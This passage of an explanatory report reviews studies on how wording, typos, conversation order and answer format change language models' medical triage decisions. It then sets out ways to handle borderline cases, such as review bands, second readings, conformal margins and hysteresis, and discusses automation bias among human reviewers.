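Step 3 is difficult to automate. Programs that measure how similar two sentences are may give a high score to "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain". In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in which each version has to imply the other. "Severe chest pain" implies "chest pain", but "chest pain" does not imply "severe chest pain", so that rewrite would fail. A second language model then judged the surviving rewrites, and a clinical expert audited them. These checks seem worthwhile, since they cite an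 earlier evaluation in which many automatic rewrites changed the meaning. They give the share as 10% to 15% in one place and 38% in another.

The study tested 16 open-source models on reworded versions of 200 medical questions. Models trained specifically on medicine were not consistently more stable than general ones. Changes in a model's confidence were also largely unrelated to changes in its answers, so a hospital cannot rely on steady confidence as a sign of steady decisions. The questions were multiple-choice and concerned diagnosis, so the rates at which answers changed would not carry over to triage.

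Doctors in step 5 disagree with each other even when the text stays the same, so a second group of doctors should also judge the original notes. Without that group, a tester cannot tell whether the answers changed because of the wording or because different doctors were answering.

### Five models and ten physicians

The largest published test of this kind is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its three questions and its approach to rewriting come from *The Medium Is the Message* (Gourabathina and three co-authors, 2025). For each case, the reader answers yes or no to whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource.

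The benchmark has 1,954 cases from exam questions, test scenarios, posts on a Reddit medical forum and messages to cancer clinics. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced four kinds of rewrite, which bring the total to 6,232 scenarios. Two kinds swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded cases in which gender might matter medically. The other two changed the tone of the forum posts and clinic messages by adding either emphasis such as "really" or hesitation such as "I think" and "maybe". The instructions kept these tone changes small by allowing at most one or two such words per sentence.

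Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 annotations, about three for each of 2,454 scenarios. The majority answer of the three physicians who read the original text counted as correct. Five models also answered each scenario three times, and each model's majority answer was used. The first column of results below covers the original texts. The second covers the forum posts and clinic messages before and after the emphatic rewrite. The third averages over all four kinds of rewrite but includes only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

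| | Accuracy on original text | Points lost under emotive wording | Change where the physician majority stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 5 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 10 | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 16 | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 5 | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 13 | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 4 | −1.3 points |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original texts but lost 10.1 points when the patient sounded more emotional. A buyer who compared only accuracy on the original texts would have ranked it first. These losses of accuracy are minimum values for the flip rate. For example, if 12% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 10 points but 14% of the answers have flipped.

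MedGemma's small losses are weak evidence in its favor. A program that always gave the most common answer would be right about 84% of the time, and rewording a question would never change its answer. MedGemma was right less often than that even on the original wording.

In one case, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether it was a side effect. In the rewrite, the patient reported "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Physicians wanted the patient to come in for tests in both versions. Four of the five models advised a visit and tests for the original but neither for the rewrite. Few doctors would send a patient home because of the word "some", even if it makes the difficulty sound milder. More often, the models recommended care that the physicians considered unnecessary, and rewriting tended to increase this.

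### How much steadier the physicians were

The physicians also lost about 5 points under emotive wording, as much as Llama did, but part of that loss probably comes from the scoring. Each physician who read an original text helped to set the correct answer, which raised the physicians' accuracy on the originals. No physician saw two versions of a case, so those who read the rewrite had not helped to set the correct answer and would have scored lower even if the text had been identical. The models never had that advantage, so their losses are a more accurate measure of the effect of wording.

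The figure of 0.8 points has the opposite problem, because Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same answer to both versions. They did this to make sure that the rewrite had not changed the right decision, but it also made the physicians inevitably appear stable. Comparing the figure with the models' losses of 1.3 to 14.2 points therefore makes the physicians look steadier than the evidence can establish.

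The researchers removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. For the question about managing at home, the physicians' majority changed in 59 of 223 cases after the emotive rewrite and in 154 of 669 after the gender swap. Gender should have made no difference in those cases, so much of this change is probably ordinary disagreement between one group of three doctors and another. Having a second group read the original texts would have shown whether it was.

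On the selected cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6% under hesitant wording, so at least 9% of its answers changed on cases where the physicians' majority answer did not. The selection does not account for the models' losses in accuracy, because nobody chose the cases based on how the models behaved.

The largest losses are harder to attribute to tone and gender. On the same question, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from about 83% to about 61% for all four kinds of rewrite. Removing a patient's gender and adding "really" are very different changes, so it would be odd for them to have the same effect. The cause could be something common to all the rewrites, such as GPT-4o's editing or a difference in how the researchers ran the original texts. Testing a fifth version, in which GPT-4o edits the text but preserves gender and tone, would help separate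 such causes from the effects of gender and tone. Qwen's losses were also large for every kind of rewrite, but GPT-4o lost more from changes of tone than from changes of gender, as one would expect if tone itself mattered.

### Capital letters, typing errors and missing words

Changes of spelling are useful for testing because they rarely raise doubts about meaning. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. A trained model changed its level for 31.5% of inputs when the capitalisation changed and for 21.0% after a single typing error. A patient who types in capitals has the same illness, so these changes of level are flips.

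KinyaMed shows how badly a model can fail, but it is weak evidence of how models usually behave. Its training texts had a uniform surface form, so the model had little chance to learn that capital letters are irrelevant. Bayizere does not claim to have proved that this caused the failure. No clinician has checked the labels, no patient has used the system, and Bayizere does not present the figures as evidence of the model's quality.

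According to the project's account of its data, a program generated the 330,000 rows from only 165 phrases. One phrase about fever and a rash accounts for 446 candidate rows that differ only in the greeting, the time expression and the closing line, and Bayizere counts those rows as one observation. In the same way, a vendor that makes 100 rewrites of each of ten notes has tested ten patients, and must calculate the margin of error from a sample of ten.

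Bayizere also found that a model loads without an error message even when its files lack the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The model then cannot process its input, so its probabilities reflect only how common each level is. It would put every message in the same level and therefore pass any test for flips. A tester can catch this by including a few messages that obviously need different levels.

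The best contrary evidence comes from *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026), which tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. The models classified the sentiment of short messages, assigned medical abstracts to disease categories and answered questions about medical notes. The texts contained typing errors, missing words, or words replaced by others that sound alike. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%, which Joshi describes as notable robustness. The alterations were severe, since the typing errors affected 10% to 50% of the letters.

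In the other 119 comparisons, performance fell by more than 5%, and in 15 of them it fell by more than half. Twelve of those 15 involved the GPT model. Missing words did the most harm. In a breakdown of 72 comparisons, performance held up or improved in 15 of 24 with typing errors and 17 of 24 with sound-alike words, but in only 8 of 24 with missing words. This is plausible, because leaving out a word may remove a clinical fact.

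One difference from the triage studies is the task. An abstract about gallbladder disease differs from one about the heart in dozens of words, so it usually lies far from the boundary between the two categories and stays on its side despite many typing errors. Neighbouring levels of urgency, by contrast, may differ by one symptom. Joshi's example fits this explanation. One of the models classified an abstract on gallbladder cancer under tumours, although the dataset labelled it digestive disease, and errors in the words "cancer" and "carcinoma" moved it to the labelled category. The abstract was near a boundary because it plausibly belonged to both categories.

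The studies also measure different things. Joshi measured average performance, which can stay the same while many answers flip. Joshi's result is good evidence that typing errors seldom ruin a model's average performance on these tasks, but a hospital would still need to count how many answers flip on its own triage notes.

In KinyaMed, a single typing error had a larger effect than Joshi's results would suggest, and the size of the change cannot explain the difference. The more likely reason is that general-purpose models learn from text by millions of people who misspell words and use capitals inconsistently, while KinyaMed's model learned from sentences assembled by a program. Vendors of small models trained for one purpose should therefore have to supply the results of a test with typing errors, even if large general models have passed similar tests.

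### Anchoring on the first complaint

Triage is usually a conversation, and the order in which facts come up also should not change the final level. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two Gemma 4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models on 425 generated conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models assigned a level on the Emergency Severity Index after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit), and at four later points.

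The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the complete written record. They scored lower with the conversations, and giving them more of a conversation hardly helped.

Srirag and colleagues altered parts of the conversations to find out which ones mattered. Deleting the first four turns changed the kappa by 0.02 to 0.21, while deleting later turns barely changed it. They conclude that the models base their decision on whatever comes first, but the models seem to depend more on the content of the complaint than on its position. When the researchers moved the complaint from the start of the conversation to the end, agreement returned to its usual level once the models reached the complaint.

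For the four open-weight models, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct level from the tokens. Its negative logarithm rose by 0.74 to 1.82 over the conversation, which means the typical probability fell to between 48% and 16% of its starting value. The models could still extract warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they had the evidence but weighted it wrongly.

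Three clinicians read 50 of the conversations and, like the models, chose when to commit to a level, though they tended to wait longer. Their kappas ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model. The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high for a scale on which nurses often disagree, so the correct level may be clearer in the generated conversations than it is with real patients. If so, ambiguous text is a less likely explanation for the models' low scores.

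Srirag and colleagues ran each model five times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority answer, which did no better than a single run at temperature zero. A majority vote reduces chance variation but cannot correct an error that most of the runs make. If each run has an 80% chance of answering "emergency", two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two majority votes of three runs each disagree only 19% of the time.

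Given these results, a tester should write the most versions of the chief complaint, because a change there is most likely to move the level. Changes later in the conversation may produce few flips only because the model gives those turns little weight, so a tester should also include some later changes that ought to raise the level. If Mr Dahl mentions his cough at the start and a nurse then measures an oxygen saturation of 86%, a model that leaves him in level 4 has failed, even if its answers are stable.

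### Carrying an old estimate forward

In a hospital, a model may also read its own earlier assessment, because the previous note is part of the record. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this with 2,000 intensive-care patients and eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, MedGemma and Gemma families. The models estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with their previous estimate added.

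For the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the earlier estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of assessments and more accurate in 30%. The average error grew in all eight models. Zeng and Zhang then kept the current data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points, or about 3 points for every 10-point increase in the earlier estimate.

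If the input includes an earlier risk estimate of 10%, a patient's new estimate might be 18%. With an earlier estimate of 30%, it would be about 24%. A hospital that calls a doctor at 20% or more would call one only in the second case, although the patient's present condition is the same in both. Some influence may be reasonable, since an earlier assessment can summarise facts missing from the current data. But if unlucky wording produced the earlier estimate, the error carries over into the next decision. A tester can measure the earlier assessment's influence by rerunning cases without it.

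Some results from the same experiments were reassuring. Neutral additions to the record did not change the estimate, and repeating information already in the record left it unchanged in 97% of cases. Estimates also correctly rose when breathing got worse and fell when it got better, though strong signs of deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points while equally strong signs of recovery lowered it by only 26.

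Zeng and Zhang's findings warrant some caution because Qwen3-8B performed poorly even without the earlier estimate, with an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. A model that can hardly distinguish between patients using the current data may be more easily influenced by a number in the notes. All eight models were also fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model might rely less on its earlier answer. Among those tested, larger versions were less affected in two model families and more affected in a third.

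### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over answer format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The most prominent test of its triage advice is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026), published in Nature Medicine. The researchers presented 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency for each case on a four-level scale from non-urgent to emergency, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the AAFP, a US association of family doctors.

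ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, but did well on the two levels in between. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the chatbot had struggled in more nuanced situations.

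The errors at both ends of the scale suggest a bias towards the middle. One of the paper's peer reviewers thought this probably reflected the distribution of the training data. Srirag and colleagues found a similar pattern in their six models, whose answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. Such a model may rarely change its answer when the wording changes and still be dangerous, because it may consistently tell a patient who is about to stop breathing to see a doctor tomorrow.

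In *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, epocrates reports that playing down the symptoms in a case shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. This is the finding closest to a wording test. Such an effect matters most in borderline cases. Multiplying the odds by 11.7 raises a 1% chance of less urgent advice to 11%, and a 20% chance to 75%.

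Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. This differs from the gender results of Gourabathina and colleagues, but ChatGPT Health is a different system, and a study of 60 cases could easily miss a small effect. The study collected only one answer per case and condition, 960 in all. That is enough to estimate average effects, but not to show whether the condition or chance changed the advice in any single case.

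Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam. It forced the chatbot to answer A, B, C or D, told it not to use its own knowledge and prevented it from asking questions. People who use a health chatbot at home impose none of these restrictions. The critics repeated part of the study on 17 scenarios with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and blame the forced format for the failures.

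The objection from Fraile Navarro and colleagues weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of what happens to people at home, but it is less reassuring for hospitals. Hospital software usually needs a fixed category to place the patient in a queue, so the exam format is closer to hospital use than to a conversation at home. If the same patient gets a different level because the answer has to be a letter, the model is also sensitive to answer format, which should not affect triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on few scenarios and did not retest ChatGPT Health itself, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

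A hospital can test the answer format in the same way as the wording. It can ask for the triage level as a letter, a number and a sentence in turn, reverse the order of the options, and compare the results. If the levels differ, the easiest remedy may be to let the model write a free answer first and then convert it to a level. The conversion can also cause flips, so it needs testing too.

None of these studies tested recent models on rewrites that keep the clinical facts and also had doctors judge the same rewrites. The five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* all date from 2025 or earlier. Srirag and colleagues and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used newer models but varied the order of a conversation or the format of the answer. Newer models may well cope better with an added "really" or "maybe", since they do better on many other tasks. But changes of tone still affected GPT-4o despite its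 high accuracy on the original texts, so a newer model's accuracy is not a reason to skip the test. The hospital or its vendor has to test the exact version and settings in use, and repeat the test when either changes.

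## Handling the cases close to a cut-off

A hospital or payer that has measured its flip rate can lower the score noise, for instance by averaging several models, but some cases will still lie close to the cut-off. It has five main options for those cases, and it can combine them:

| Method | What happens near the cut-off | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review band | A person decides | Staff time and delay | The reviewer copies the software, or reviewers disagree with each other |
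| Second reading | The software acts only if two readings agree | A second measurement or model | Both readings contain the same error |
| Altered copies | The software refuses if copies of the record get different answers | More computing, and review of the refusals | The copies leave out the kind of change that matters |
| Separate entry and exit cut-offs | An alert starts at one score and ends at a lower one | Alerts last longer | An alert that started by chance also lasts longer |
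| Graded response | The patient gets something between yes and no | More kinds of care to organise | There are more boundaries to cross, or no sensible middle option |

### A review band of ±0.05

If the software acts alone on the earlier example of 10,000 cases with f = 2 and σ = 0.03, booking early appointments for patients above the cut-off and routine ones for the rest, noise puts about 480 of them on the wrong side. With a review band of ±0.05, a person reviews every case that scores within 0.05 of the cut-off. The band is 0.10 wide, so it contains 0.10 × 2 = 20% of the cases, or 2,000.

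A flip escapes the band only if the error carries the score across the cut-off and at least 0.05 beyond it. The formula for the total number of flips still applies, but the integral of Q(u) now starts at u = 0.05/σ = 1.67 instead of 0, which reduces it from 0.399 to 0.0198. The share of cases that escape is 2 × 0.06 × 0.0198, or 0.24%. The band therefore catches about 95% of the flips and leaves about 24. Other widths give these results:

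| Band | Cases sent to review | Flips left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 480 |
| ±0.02 | 800 | 180 |
| ±0.03 | 1,200 | 100 |
| ±0.05 | 2,000 | 24 |
| ±0.07 | 2,800 | 4 |

Reviewing every case within ±0.05 of the cut-off takes 800 reviews and prevents about 300 flips, which is fewer than three reviews per prevented flip. Widening the band to ±0.07 takes another 800 reviews and prevents only 20 more flips, which is 40 reviews per prevented flip.

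Real bands will probably catch fewer flips than this, because the calculation assumes bell-curve errors of the same size for every case. In the earlier example of missing blood results, a default value moved some scores by 0.20 and caused 80 flips. A band of ±0.05 would catch only a quarter of them, because most of the scores would land beyond it. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) gives a measured example from models that answer questions about medical images. It ranked answers by entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every possible answer the same probability. Refusing the least certain 20% of answers lowered the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share that flipped when the question was reworded from 12.1% to 5.7%. By those figures, the refused answers contained about 62% of the flips.

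If an insurer approves high-scoring requests and already sends the rest to a reviewer, a vendor's review band has the same effect as a higher cut-off. The lower half of the band changes nothing, because those requests already go to review. The upper half sends another 1,000 requests to review, as raising the cut-off by 0.05 would.

### The edges of the band

A band replaces one boundary with two. Noise moves about 480 cases across each edge, so about 960 take a different route than they would without noise, twice as many as crossed the original cut-off. However, crossing an edge changes only who decides the case. If the reviewer and the software would disagree on a tenth of these cases, about 96 decisions change, compared with about 480 without the band.

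The edges of the band also matter less if the hospital puts them in the right place. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow with the basic rule in 1970, which decides when software should refuse to answer by comparing the risk of an error with the loss from refusing. Suppose a specialist's second look at a woman with an ovarian tumour prevents half of the expected loss from the software's decision, and uses resources worth 0.3 units, where one unit is the harm of an unnecessary extensive operation. The second look is worthwhile if the expected loss is more than 0.6 units. Not referring a woman whose probability of cancer is p has an expected loss of 9p, which is more than 0.6 if p is above 0.067. Referring her has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is more than 0.6 if p is below 0.40. The best band therefore runs from 0.067 to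 0.40, and extends much further above the cut-off of 0.10 than below it.

If the edges of the review band are set where review and automatic decision are equally good on average, crossing an edge by chance does almost no harm. With a band of ±0.05 chosen only to absorb noise, crossing an edge can do considerable harm if review takes weeks or the reviewers refuse far more cases than they should.

### Second readings and altered copies

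Another way to find the unstable cases is to measure again. Suppose a second nurse repeats the measurement behind each of the 10,000 scores, and the two errors are independent. The two decisions disagree in about 680 cases, which go to a person. In another 140 or so, both readings fall on the wrong side of the cut-off and nobody notices. A review band of ±0.02 would send more cases to review (800) and miss more flips (180). The second measurement does better because it adds information about the patient, which running fixed software again on the same record does not.

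A different model can also act as the second reader. In Zhou and Li (2026), *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, six language models sorted 300 patients' messages into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician, or emergency care. The software would accept an answer only if two models agreed, so between 32% and 43% of the messages would go to a person, a heavy workload for a system meant to save time. Agreement was a reliable sign of a correct answer for self-care but not for urgent review. Two models that learned from similar text can easily make the same mistake, and only 37 of the messages belonged in the urgent category. Another language model also wrote the first version of the reference answers, and the two researchers revised 38% of them, so these results are only a rough guide.

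A third method makes altered copies of each incoming record, as in the tests described earlier, and makes no decision if the copies get different answers. With 20 copies and σ = 0.03, the chance that every copy gets the same answer as the original is about 3% for a case 0.03 from the cut-off, 38% at 0.05 and 82% at 0.07. The check therefore works like a review band with gradual edges. Unlike a fixed band, it widens for patients whose scores are especially noisy, and it also works for language models that give no score. It could have stopped many of the changes of level that Bayizere found after altering capital letters.

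The check can't correct an error already in the record. If a nurse counts 15 breaths instead of 22, all the copies will vary around 15 and probably produce the same result. A new set of random copies may also give a different result, which can be avoided by using the same set of alterations every time. Scoring 20 copies of 10,000 records takes 200,000 runs, which requires very little computing for a regression but may require a lot for a large language model.

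### Choosing the margin with a guarantee

In selective prediction, a model answers some cases and refuses others. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. Refusing more cases can lower the risk but also lowers coverage. If the loss is 1 when two readings disagree and 0 otherwise, the selective risk is the disagreement rate among the cases the model answers.

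A hospital can choose the margin, the distance from the cut-off at which the software may decide alone, so that this rate stays below a target:

1. Choose the target, such as 5%, and list the margins to try.
2. Take held-out cases, one per patient, and obtain two readings of each.
3. For every margin, count the cases outside it and the disagreements among them.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate.
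5. Use the smallest margin whose bound is below the target. If there is none, send every case to a person.

The bound is necessary because a small sample can have few disagreements by luck. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 59 cases without a disagreement, the bound is 4.95%, just under the target. One disagreement raises the required number to 93 cases, and two raise it to 124. Only cases outside the margin count toward these numbers, so the hospital needs to start with a larger sample.

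The more margins the hospital tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to meet the target by chance. If it tries 50, the simplest correction is to allow each bound a 0.1% chance of being wrong instead of 5%, which raises the minimum number of cases from 59 to 135. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this correction and returns no cut-off if the target cannot be met. The general method comes from *Learn then Test* (2021). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that searching for the point where the observed error meets the target is not enough, because a stricter cut-off does not always make the remaining answers more accurate.

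The guarantee holds on average across future cases that resemble the held-out ones. It doesn't extend to individual patients, and it can fail for a group that makes up a small part of the sample.

### Eleven compressed models and a 5% target

Lazem and Teahan applied this method to a router, a program that chooses which model handles a case, in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (October 2026). They compressed eleven language models by rounding their weights, which cut the largest model's memory use to about 30% of the original. Each compressed model accepted or rejected facts and answers extracted from patients' case reports. If a decision was too close, the router sent it to the uncompressed version of the model. They used half of the 2,500 decisions to set the margins for escalation and the other half to test them.

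With a 5% target, the compressed models disagreed with the uncompressed ones on an average of 2.9% of the cases they served. On the escalated cases, the average was 45.3%, so the compressed model's answer matched the uncompressed model's little more often than a coin toss would. These figures measure agreement with the uncompressed model, not clinical correctness. Lazem and Teahan point out that the task was also narrower than triage or coverage review.

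Their claim that escalation catches almost all of the disagreement seems too strong. In their recommended set-up, the models escalated about 10% of decisions on average. Out of 1,000 decisions, there would be about 45 disagreements among the 100 escalated and 26 among the 900 served, so escalation would catch fewer than two thirds of the disagreements.

The most important result for payers is that a single margin for both answers can hide high disagreement on the rarer one. With a single margin, one model's disagreement reached 17.4% on the rejections it served, even though its overall rate met the target. That model rejected only about 7% of items, so its acceptances dominated the average. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate margins for acceptances and rejections. Three of the models then had to escalate every rejection, one of them because it had only four rejections from which to set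 the margin. As the share of rejections varied from 5% to 50%, disagreement reached 9.5% with a single margin but never exceeded 3.9% with separate ones. An insurer should likewise calculate the bound separately for approvals and refusals, and for each group of patients large enough to allow it.

### Separate cut-offs for entering and leaving an alert

When a score is recalculated through the day, as in sepsis alarms, a patient near the cut-off can go in and out of an alert repeatedly. Suppose a patient's underlying score is steady at 25, each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the alert is on whenever a reading is 25 or more. With a reading every 15 minutes, the alert will switch on or off about 48 times a day. If the alert starts at 25 but ends only when a reading falls below 20, it will switch about once a day. Real readings are correlated, so both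 numbers would be lower.

Using separate cut-offs to start and end an alert does not prevent the first false alert, and it makes that alert last longer. A patient with an underlying score of 22 reaches the starting cut-off of 25 in about 7% of readings. The resulting alert usually ends at the next reading if 25 is the only cut-off, but it lasts a little over an hour and a half on average if the ending cut-off is 20. Requiring two high readings in a row to start an alert would reduce false alerts, but it would delay true ones by at least 15 minutes.

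The alert no longer depends on the current score alone. Two patients who both score 22 will have different statuses if one scored 26 an hour ago. That is reasonable for an alarm, but harder to defend when places are scarce. A care programme with 30 places could let enrolled patients stay until they drop below 40th on the list, which would stop people from losing help over a trivial change in rank. A newcomer ranked 29th might then have to wait while someone ranked 38th keeps a place.

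### Answers between yes and no

Some decisions can have intermediate outcomes. Suppose a payer grants either 12 sessions of physiotherapy or none, and noise flips 480 of its 10,000 decisions. It could instead use three cut-offs and grant 0, 4, 8 or 12 sessions. If the density of scores is the same at each cut-off, noise now changes 1,440 decisions, but each change involves four sessions instead of 12. The total is 5,760 sessions under both systems, but with three cut-offs hardly anyone gains or loses all 12 through noise. Because the flip rate triples, a payer that judged the new system by that rate alone would reject it.

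An operation can't be given in part, but Mrs Berg's clinic could offer another scan to women close to its cut-off. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from deferring to a clinician. If Mrs Berg's CA125 result is missing, asking for it is cheaper than a specialist's review and more likely to resolve her case. If her record is complete and her score is still 0.101, asking for more information may not help.

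Language models are poor at choosing between these options by themselves. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) told models that they could decline to diagnose psychiatric cases. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts considered to have too little information. One model declined more often, but it declined nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information. A hospital should therefore set the rule for declining outside the model, for example by requiring certain fields or checking altered copies of the case.

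### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

Most of these methods send some cases to a person, who can open the scan, telephone the surgeon or notice that the record belongs to another patient. The software's confidence is also lowest in the band around the cut-off, so the reviewer doesn't need to be very accurate to improve on its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

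The most relevant cases for a review band are those in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of 48 such cases. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The sample is small, but plausible supporting evidence seems to make a wrong answer much harder to resist.

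Automation bias means accepting a computer's recommendation despite contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A deployed product would normally be wrong less often, but a review band contains the cases in which software is most likely to be wrong. With a well-calibrated score and a cut-off of 0.50, nearly half of the software's answers in the band would be wrong.

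Training and experience have not removed the effect. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning (73.3% against 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx).

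Other studies found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Good advice corrected 29 wrong judgements, so on this measure the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but cites a study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is some evidence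 against wholesale copying, although the trial did not deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

These studies tested clinicians, not insurers' reviewers, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage decisions. They are still relevant to rules such as the one in Medicare's WISeR pilot, which requires a clinician to review every denial. If reviewers of the 2,000 cases in the band copied the software's answer 40% of the time, about 180 of the 455 flips in the band would remain. With the 24 flips outside the band, the total would be over 200, compared with 24 if reviewers never copied the software.

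### Hiding the score

One remedy is to hide the software's answer from the reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI was wrong, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, and those who saw its prediction were right 50%. A third condition replaced the prediction with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked without AI.

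The message itself therefore seems to have influenced them, perhaps because they took the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment also favored the method, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas software in real use has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

A hospital could also hide the reason for the review by mixing borderline cases with ordinary ones. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that design, so the hospital should check whether it avoids the undertreatment. It would also increase the workload. The hospital could instead have reviewers record a judgement before seeing the score. The physicians in the dermatology study did this and still changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but recording the first answer lets the hospital measure how often the software changes a reviewer's mind. Explaining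 the software's answer is not a dependable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

### Reviewers' time and consistency

The time each case takes largely determines how wide a band a hospital can review. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which physicians spent an average of 519 seconds on a diagnostic case with a language model and 565 seconds without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the 2,000 cases in the band would take 300 hours at about nine minutes each, or 133 hours at the pace a former EviCore doctor described, which was 15 decisions an hour, or four minutes each. Coverage reviews may need less time than diagnostic cases, but four minutes is little time to read a long record.

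Reviewers may also rely more on the software when they are rushed. Research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it under time pressure, their errors were larger. A payer that widens its band without hiring more reviewers could therefore lose some of the benefit.

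Even reviewers who never see the score will sometimes disagree. If the software scored the 2,000 cases in the band again with new errors, about 580 of its decisions, or 29%, would change. Review therefore makes decisions more consistent only if two reviewers would disagree on fewer than 29% of these cases. In the Boston triage study, nurses and a researcher disagreed on 23% of all patients, and they may well have disagreed more often on borderline ones. Reviewers of patients' written messages also lack an established scale, as Bayizere found no instrument in any language validated for judging urgency from a patient's text alone.

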